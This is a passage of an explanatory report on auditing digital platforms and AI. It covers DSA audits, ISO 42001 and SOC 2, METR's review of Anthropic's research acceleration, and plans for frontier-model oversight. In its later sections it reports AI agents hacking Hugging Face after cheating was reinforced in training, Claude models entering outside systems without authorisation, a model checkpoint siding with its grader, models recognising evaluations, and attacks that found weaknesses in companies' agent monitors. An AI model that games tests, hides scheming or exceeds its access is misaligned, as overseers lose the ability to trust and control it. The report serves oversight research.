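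Holznagel objects that Article 37 audits are supposed to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the company's reading of it. A company that writes its own criteria can make them easy to meet. For example, Facebook must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. It defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves and explain their reasoning. He regards disagreement between them as useful, like disagreement between lower courts.

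Holznagel has the better argument on who should set the criterion, since a benchmark chosen by the audited platform is hardly neutral. But his remedy depends on auditors being willing to contradict their clients, and X replaced the auditor that contradicted it. The Commission could define the duties itself, as it did in its guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with those guidelines. This gives auditors the fixed benchmark they want without letting the platform write it. The risk is that long guidelines turn into a checklist, as the American nursing home rules did.

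### A larger role for researchers and civil society

Other critics want more audits by people the platforms don't pay. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* that firms under contract to a platform may cater to its interests, and that researchers, journalists and campaign groups should carry out their own audits. They say that outsiders need access to models and data, because asking a system questions and observing its answers reveals too little.

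The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks, and detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Hartmann and colleagues want the same access for campaign groups and investigative journalists. Such access would help most with questions that auditors avoid, such as what an algorithm shows to teenagers. But researchers choose subjects that interest them, and nobody requires them to repeat their checks every year or to cover the more routine obligations. They also depend on the platforms to hand over the data, and X's fine was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

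Holznagel more modestly proposes that auditors ask outsiders for evidence. The Delegated Regulation already lets auditors use approved researchers' published findings when they audit systemic risks. An auditor who had asked campaign groups about Facebook's feed would have heard that the setting didn't last, and could have checked this on a phone.

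## ISO 42001, SOC 2 and EU conformity assessment

The DSA requires large platforms to hire an auditor. Many other AI companies hire one because a customer wants proof of good management before signing a contract. That proof is usually an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. A third document, the EU declaration of conformity, will become a legal condition for selling some AI systems in Europe.

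| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's system for managing AI | Controls that a company describes | A high-risk AI system |
| Who checks | A certification body the organisation hires | An accounting firm the company hires | The provider itself, in most cases |
| Who sets the scope | The organisation | The company | The law, though the provider defines the system's purpose |
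| Must anyone test the AI system? | Not the certifier; the organisation plans its own tests | No | Yes, the provider |
| After a bad finding | No certificate until the organisation deals with serious failures | Customers can read about the failure in the report | The provider may not sell the system until it complies |

### What each document covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. An organisation that follows the standard must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, set objectives, check whether it meets them and correct failures. The standard lists 38 controls, including one on testing, but sets no maximum error rate. The organisation must justify leaving out any of the controls.

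SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A company's managers describe a system and the controls that protect it, and an accountant examines whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The controls must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which includes accuracy. Without asking the medical chatbot any questions, an accountant could confirm that only authorised staff can change it. The AICPA stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Software vendors use the word "compliance" for SOC 2, but the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that the examinations never use it.

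The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers to test high-risk AI systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A system is high-risk if it has certain sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval. But the provider chooses the test thresholds, and for most of the sensitive uses it also does the whole assessment itself, signs the declaration that the system complies, and keeps the technical file in case an authority asks for it.

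Some systems for identifying people by their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider follows recognised standards. Products such as medical devices go through their existing approval procedures, which often also involve a notified body. The medicines chatbot would probably be in this group. A notified body that doubts the provider's tests can demand more tests or run its own.

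These duties have not begun because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider can also avoid most of them if it decides that its system poses no significant risk and records its reasons. The Dutch auditors who surveyed government AI had already noticed the incentive to reach that conclusion.

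### From scope statement to certificate

Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot wants an ISO 42001 certificate. It also sells a chatbot for people with depression, which has drawn more complaints. The company's scope statement covers only "the design, testing and operation of the medicines chatbot", so the certifier will not examine the depression chatbot.

The company lists the ways the medicines chatbot could hurt someone and decides that dangerous advice is the worst. It writes a testing procedure, makes the medical director responsible for approving updates, and sets a limit of five dangerous answers per thousand. It then audits itself, and its managers review the results.

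The certifier's auditor first reads the documents to see whether the company is ready. She then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. Of the ten updates in her sample, two went out without the medical director's approval. The company has to find the cause and fix it, which makes patients a little safer. A colleague who took no part in the audit reviews her report and grants the certificate, which lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

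The company's test consists of 1,000 single questions, and only two of the answers were dangerous. Real patients sometimes have longer conversations. When a patient mentions a blood thinner at the start and asks about a headache 20 messages later, the chatbot may recommend ibuprofen, which could make her bleed. Suppose patients hold 10,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them long, and 5 percent of the long ones contain dangerous advice. The short conversations produce 18 dangerous answers (9,000 × 0.002) and the long ones 50. The total of 68 is more than three times the 20 expected from the test and exceeds the company's limit of 50.

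Every record the auditor saw was accurate, and the company did what the standard requires. An auditor who knew how chatbots fail might have asked about long conversations. Complaints from hospitals might also expose the problem later, if the company investigates them properly.

### The case for auditing the process

Testing the chatbot would not have settled the matter either. If an auditor asks 500 questions and gets no dangerous answer, she can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about six in a thousand. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.) To show with the same confidence that a fatal answer occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, she would need about 300,000 clean test conversations, and they would have to resemble the ones patients have. Some harm also takes months to appear, as when a patient slowly stops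 taking a drug she needs. A test result goes out of date when the chatbot is next updated, perhaps a week later, but a working procedure for testing updates still applies.

Auditors also lack agreed measures of safety. Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, said in a talk that organisations were each coming up with their own frameworks (Brown, 2026, *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust*). An auditor who invents a test may measure the wrong thing precisely. Auditors may also be unable to run any tests, because AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

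Good organisations also catch problems that no one thought to test for. A hospital pharmacist might notice that the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names. If the company takes her call seriously, it can trace the fault and warn other hospitals the same day. An auditor can check for this by tracing what staff did about past complaints. Some procedures, such as a patient's right to have a person review a decision, are worth checking for their own sake, as defenders of rule-checking in Sweden argued.

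All this favours auditing procedures only if the procedures work. An auditor could test that by putting a known fault into a copy of the chatbot and seeing whether the company's checks catch it. Nursing home inspectors similarly tested a process by its results when they marked the knots on residents' restraints.

### Whether certificates predict better results

ISO 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence on whether certified companies have safer AI. ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. Studies of older management standards are the nearest substitute, and their results are mixed.

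David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so this is a weak test of whether a safety certificate would work. It does show that a certificate can be associated with commercial success and still be a poor indicator of harm.

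ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a closer match because it is meant to reduce a harm but sets no limit on it. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities covered by air pollution law and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others. They tried to adjust for cleaner facilities being more likely to seek certification, though statistical adjustments can't rule that out. Philippe Barla (2007) found weaker evidence of improvement at Quebec's pulp and paper mills, where one kind of water pollution fell after certification and another did not.

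These averages don't rule out disasters. The French company PIP made breast implants under the EU's conformity rules. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required a notified body to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records unless it had evidence of a problem. The woman who brought the case argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch, so a closer reading of the paperwork might also have caught it. EU law now requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers.

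Together, the studies suggest that an ISO 42001 certificate may be a modest sign of a better-run company. They give a hospital no reason to treat the certificate as a test of the chatbot's answers.

### The allegations against Delve

Any such sign disappears if the auditor doesn't do the work. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous Substack writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former client, alleged that Delve had produced fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious certification firms abroad, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

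Delve's founders deny this. One of them, Karun Kaushik, called the posts "a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. The founders also called the posts a cyberattack and a smear campaign. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, and that several clients, including the AI company Lovable, announced they were moving to rivals. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Neither step shows that the allegations are true, since a client or investor may distance itself from Delve to protect its own reputation, and The Tech's report cites no finding by a court or regulator.

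Accountants had worried about this part of the market before anyone accused Delve. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, reported that dozens of software vendors were promising SOC 2 results in weeks or even hours and sending clients to small accounting firms that signed large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an audit firm, described reports that were "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman competes with the cheap firms, so he had an interest in criticizing them. The vendors replied that their tools make SOC 2 easier to obtain, and the accountants agreed that pulling evidence directly from a client's systems is better than collecting screenshots.

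The business arrangements resemble those in Gujarat, except that a vendor stands between auditor and auditee. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about vendors that set the audit fee as part of a package, impose fixed deadlines or supply most of an auditor's clients. It also warns against advertising a "100% pass rate". An auditor who depends on one vendor for work risks losing many clients by reporting a failure.

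The AICPA has since told the accountants who review other firms' work that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as unreasonably short deadlines, they may pick about five engagements and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The guidance does not name Delve. Comparing engagements is a sensible way to detect invented work because false records often look too similar, like the pollution readings just under Gujarat's legal limit. A template could explain identical wording, but companies with different risks shouldn't all need the same tests. The reviewers are still comparing files, though, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat returned to the chimney to measure the pollution again.

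### Attempts to add competence and testing

ISO has tried to improve the firms that certify organisations to ISO 42001. It reasoned that their auditors need specialised knowledge of AI, and set extra requirements for these firms in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). The standard covers technical competence, conflicts of interest and the scope of certificates. Its longest annexes, about 14 of 31 pages, concern how long an audit should take. Minimum hours make it harder to sell a certificate after a few hours' work, and a competent auditor is more likely to ask about long conversations. But the standard still concerns certifying management systems, so a certifier can follow it without running the client's AI.

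The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Its draft criteria add points on model monitoring, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt manipulation, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). If the AICPA approves them, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. They would direct accountants to the right risks, but the accountants would still examine the company's controls. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a second proposal, on how companies describe the system under examination. A customer can learn from that description which products the company left out of the examination.

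Accounting firms often sell reviews of a company's AI controls separately from tests of its AI systems. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance over AI controls as a service distinct from its existing work testing and validating AI tools, so a client could buy the assurance without the testing.

A joint offering that the AICPA announced in October 2026 combines the two by pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents, created the standard. The partners call the result the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It includes technical tests repeated every quarter, according to Avani Desai (2026)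 in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm, Schellman, was the first to audit against AIUC-1, so she is describing a service it sells.

KPMG (2026) reports that its own AI platform, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests, covering invented answers, unsafe content and attempts to hijack the system with hidden instructions. These are real tests of the system, and one like them could catch the ibuprofen answer if it included long conversations. But a customer would also need to know how many tests the platform failed and how many failures the auditor would have accepted.

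The client still chooses and pays the auditor. AIUC both writes the standard and approves the auditors, whereas ISO leaves approval to separate accreditation bodies. AIUC's insurance business may benefit patients and customers, since whoever pays for an agent's mistakes has reason to want tests that find them. That incentive would be weaker if AIUC earned more from issuing certificates than it or its insurers lost on claims.

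Quarterly retesting is a large improvement on a yearly audit, but a company that updates its chatbot every week would still release about 12 untested versions between rounds. The company would have to check those itself, so the SOC 2 half of the package is useful if it includes the controls on updates. A narrow scope can undermine both halves. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of a whole system. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification from Schellman "validates" that the agents "operate safely", a broader claim than any fixed set of tests can support.

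## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

An ISO 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI. A few outside reviewers now go further with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their reviews, the closest thing in AI to a performance audit, assess what unreleased models can do and whether the company has described the risks accurately.

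One of the deepest outside reviews took place in autumn 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's public risk report had understated the change. But Anthropic had the right to cut confidential information from METR's report, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative.

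### The question and the evidence

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, that METR set out to learn whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any increase was due to AI. The second question matters because a model that helps build a better successor could speed up progress again and again, leaving people less time to check whether each new model was safe.

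Anthropic's safety policy already included a threshold for AI speeding up research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The threshold gave readers a number to compare METR's results with, though Anthropic, the company under review, had chosen it.

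*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, adds that they saw scores for models Anthropic had never released. They also learned when most employees first got access to each model, which let them place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

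Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to run the unreleased models itself. It did its own analysis of measurements Anthropic had made, so it could have caught a mistake in how Anthropic scored a model only by spotting it in the records. The engineering colleges in Gujarat, by contrast, went back and measured the pollution again.

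### How METR reached "about twice"

METR's main measurement compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The index combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the true uncertainty because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than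 other companies' models.

The comparison depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. If the index had been rising by 13 points a year, the later rate of 19 points a year would be only about one and a half times as fast.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous critic, proposes another explanation. OpenAI roughly doubled its rate of progress in 2024 when it introduced models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so it may simply have gained the same benefit a year later.

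METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it guesses that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause.

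The team also drew on interviews and internal data for its final judgement. Most members settled on "about twice", though the team said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Fixing a bug usually qualifies, because the program then either passes its tests or fails them, but deciding which research idea to pursue next does not.

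Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Cotra assumes that research depends equally on people's work and on computing power for experiments, so making people faster speeds up discoveries only by the square root of that amount. To double overall progress, she estimates, researchers would have to make discoveries two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much work. She then raises this to about ten times as much because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Her model is very simple, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't treat a productivity survey as a measure of progress.

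### What the company had told the public

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it makes its case about how dangerous its models are. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

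An auditor who checked the public statement against the 1.97 figure could have passed it, since 1.97 is less than two. METR considered what readers would take from the statement and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

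METR had been just as critical of the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few employees and counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded METR. Checking the reasoning was worthwhile even though the conclusion was right, because the same weak survey might have supported a wrong conclusion about the next model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

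The November finding had a less certain effect. Cotra reports that in the week METR published it, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought METR's results showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have hastened the admission, but Anthropic was already close to making it. METR cannot make the company slow down or change its plans.

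### What Anthropic removed

METR and Anthropic had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

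Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

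An earlier review shows that publication doesn't always require cutting so much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to a METR summary reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Except where METR noted otherwise, the report left out nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because an account of misbehaving agents is less useful to a rival than an account of how a company doubled its pace.

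Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. If rapid progress is dangerous, helping other companies match it could also make everyone less safe. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which reason explains each one.

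In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can give an opinion without publishing the client's ledger because accountants largely agree on how to audit one. AI evaluators have no such agreement (METR's own team was divided over the size of the speed-up), so they need to see one another's evidence to develop better methods.

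A second team could examine the unredacted evidence and report whether it reached the same estimate. This would show how much the result depended on METR's judgement without requiring anyone to publish trade secrets, though the public would still not see the evidence.

### Unpaid but invited

METR is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI developers. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it uses for research and evaluations. It could probably withstand losing a company's goodwill. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

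METR therefore doesn't take the kind of fee that corrupted Gujarat's pollution auditors. But Anthropic invited it in and can decline to invite it again. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the blogger SE Gyges (2026), argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

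In November 2026, two months after Gyges wrote, METR contradicted Anthropic's risk report while the company was preparing to go public. That makes it harder to argue that METR is lenient with its friends, but it doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR could publish the criticism only on terms Anthropic had agreed to.

Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October, when it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who work in the building can notice things they would not have known to ask for, as GAO's auditors did at the government corporations, and they also get to know the people they are evaluating.

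Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested an alternative that is close to the reverse of METR's position. Under his rule, "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Gujarat adopted much the same rule for its permanent scheme. For AI, the rule would let auditing grow beyond what donors will fund.

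### What each kind of access allows

Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguished "black-box" access, in which an auditor can only send a system questions and read its answers, from "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and staff.

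| Access | What the auditor could do | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and have doctors grade the answers | The chatbot gives certain dangerous answers, and roughly how often it does so on questions like hers |
| Model internals | Use the model's own calculations to search for questions that make it fail, or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards disappear | How well the safeguards hold up against attacks she would not have thought of |
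| Documents and staff | Read the company's test records and ask why it released an update | Whether the company tested the chatbot properly and acted on what it found |

A reviewer can have extensive access of one kind and lack another. METR had a great deal of the third kind at Anthropic but could not query the unreleased models. It could estimate the company's rate of progress from records, but it would have needed the models themselves to check whether the scores were right.

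By 2026 some evaluators were asking to examine a model's training as well as the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in July that a model might start scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer does not share, partway through training. Further training might then hide the behaviour before anyone outside tested the model. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators would test copies of the model saved during training. At the second, they would examine the training data and what the model did with it. At the third and deepest, they would review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

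Apollo has tried the first level on an OpenAI model. It gave saved copies some extra training and put them in a scenario about breaking a promise. A late copy sided with whatever would grade it, against the developer's wishes, 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier copy. The result shows that such behaviour can change a lot during training, but because the later copy was worse, it isn't an example of the pattern Apollo fears most, in which the behaviour appears and then disappears from view. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself.

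OpenAI's handling of a 2026 incident shows why the scope of an outside review matters. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working through about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. On the day METR published its findings, OpenAI disclosed that cheating had become more common during a training run for the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. MINT Research notes that METR's investigation "stopped at the edge of the training run", so the public learned about the likely cause only from OpenAI.

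### Testing a model without showing the questions

METR also tests models before release, and its *Updates* list evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's servers usually reveals her questions to the company, which could train its next model to answer them. She could avoid this by running the model on her own computer, but then the company would have to give her the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole them could copy the model.

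In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way around this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model already on the market. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. After both sides approved the code that would run there, they sent in the model and AVERI's questions, both encrypted. The model answered inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content.

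MINT Research supplies the details of AVERI's test, which differed from METR's work at Anthropic in almost every respect.

| | METR at Anthropic | AVERI's test of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks | July and August 2026 |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None, though AVERI accepts free use of models from AI companies |
| Subject | The speed of progress and its causes | Answers to unused questions from an established safety test |
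| Access | Internal data and staff, but no use of unreleased models | Queries only, with the questions hidden from Google |
| Result | Published, with most of the best evidence removed | A confidential report to Google, with no published score |

AVERI measured the model's behaviour directly, which METR did not do with Anthropic's unreleased models. But the project was a pilot of the method, and its partners chose to publish only the method and the finding that it worked. Publishing the model's score would not have exposed the questions or the weights, so the enclave doesn't explain why the score was withheld. Google may have used the confidential report to improve the model, or may not have acted on it.

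Even with the enclave, AVERI had to trust Google in part, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to confirm that the machine was running the approved version. The computing overhead was under 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review were a much larger burden, which may matter a good deal to an evaluator with a few weeks before a release.

If other developers adopt enclaves, they will find it harder to cite the risk of model theft as a reason to refuse outside tests. But an enclave can't hide what a METR researcher learns in an interview, so confidentiality agreements and careful publication will still have to protect that information.

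### Levels of assurance and internal audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that help readers tell a short test from a deep investigation. The lowest level covers a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest requires continuous checks that would still work if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. METR's work at Anthropic was far from the highest level because a dishonest company could have refused the most revealing requests or altered the data, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did either.

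The levels could discourage developers from advertising a week of questions as a full audit, particularly as new rules and commitments oblige them to hire auditors. But the levels describe only how thoroughly an auditor investigated, so a company could earn the highest level and still receive a terrible report on its safety.

Continuous checking is easier for people who already work at the company. Many large firms have an internal audit team that reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that such a team would give AI companies' boards a more accurate picture of the risks. A developer can employ its own auditors, contract the work out, or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems best and can see secrets the company won't show outsiders, while a contractor may find it easier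 to criticise a senior manager. Either way, the public would rarely see the report.

Internal auditors have plenty to test. Anthropic, for example, checks training tasks for flaws that could teach a model bad habits. MINT Research reports that Anthropic admitted in a 2026 risk update that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of these checks and had not caught some flawed tasks until after training. An auditor could plant flawed tasks among the sound ones and count how many the checks caught.

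Outsiders have already tested some controls in this way. According to METR's list, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research. Confirming that the companies had a monitoring policy would not have revealed these weaknesses. But three weeks is short, and the companies change their systems constantly. An internal team could repeat the attacks every month, and outsiders could redo a sample to check that the team was still making a real effort.

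### When a test becomes a ritual

A repeated test can also become a formality. If AVERI's questions became the standard safety test for new models and every developer learned to pass it, companies might keep running it for years because a contract or regulator required it, even though it no longer revealed any problems. New questions would prevent models from memorising the answers, but would not help if they all covered the same few dangers. Cotra warns that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on safety tests.

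Even a demanding test covers only what the evaluator tried. The medicines chatbot passed a thousand single questions and still gave bad advice in long conversations. Models also increasingly show signs of recognising evaluations, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use. Evaluators can reduce these problems by changing their methods and by comparing test results with records of real use, if the developer gives them access to those records.

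## The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that outside auditors would assess the safety controls on their most capable AI models. In December, the companies agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the year. Nobody has settled how the auditors should work, so they could either check paperwork or test whether the controls work.

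Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, not only to future systems smarter than people.

### What the companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page accord. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work and the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the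 company deals with the problems.

The outside auditor therefore has to do more than confirm that the controls exist. But her audit still doesn't establish whether the models are safe, because a company could have excellent controls against the wrong dangers.

One promise, to ensure that the companies' models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, is easy to turn into an audit criterion. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. An auditor could start by trying to reproduce each of those incidents.

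The accord creates no legal duties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

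### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates. A White House task force, which formally adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed some with the companies in early December. Elon Musk had signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names his rocket company SpaceX, which now owns it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company committed to:

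| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Published a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
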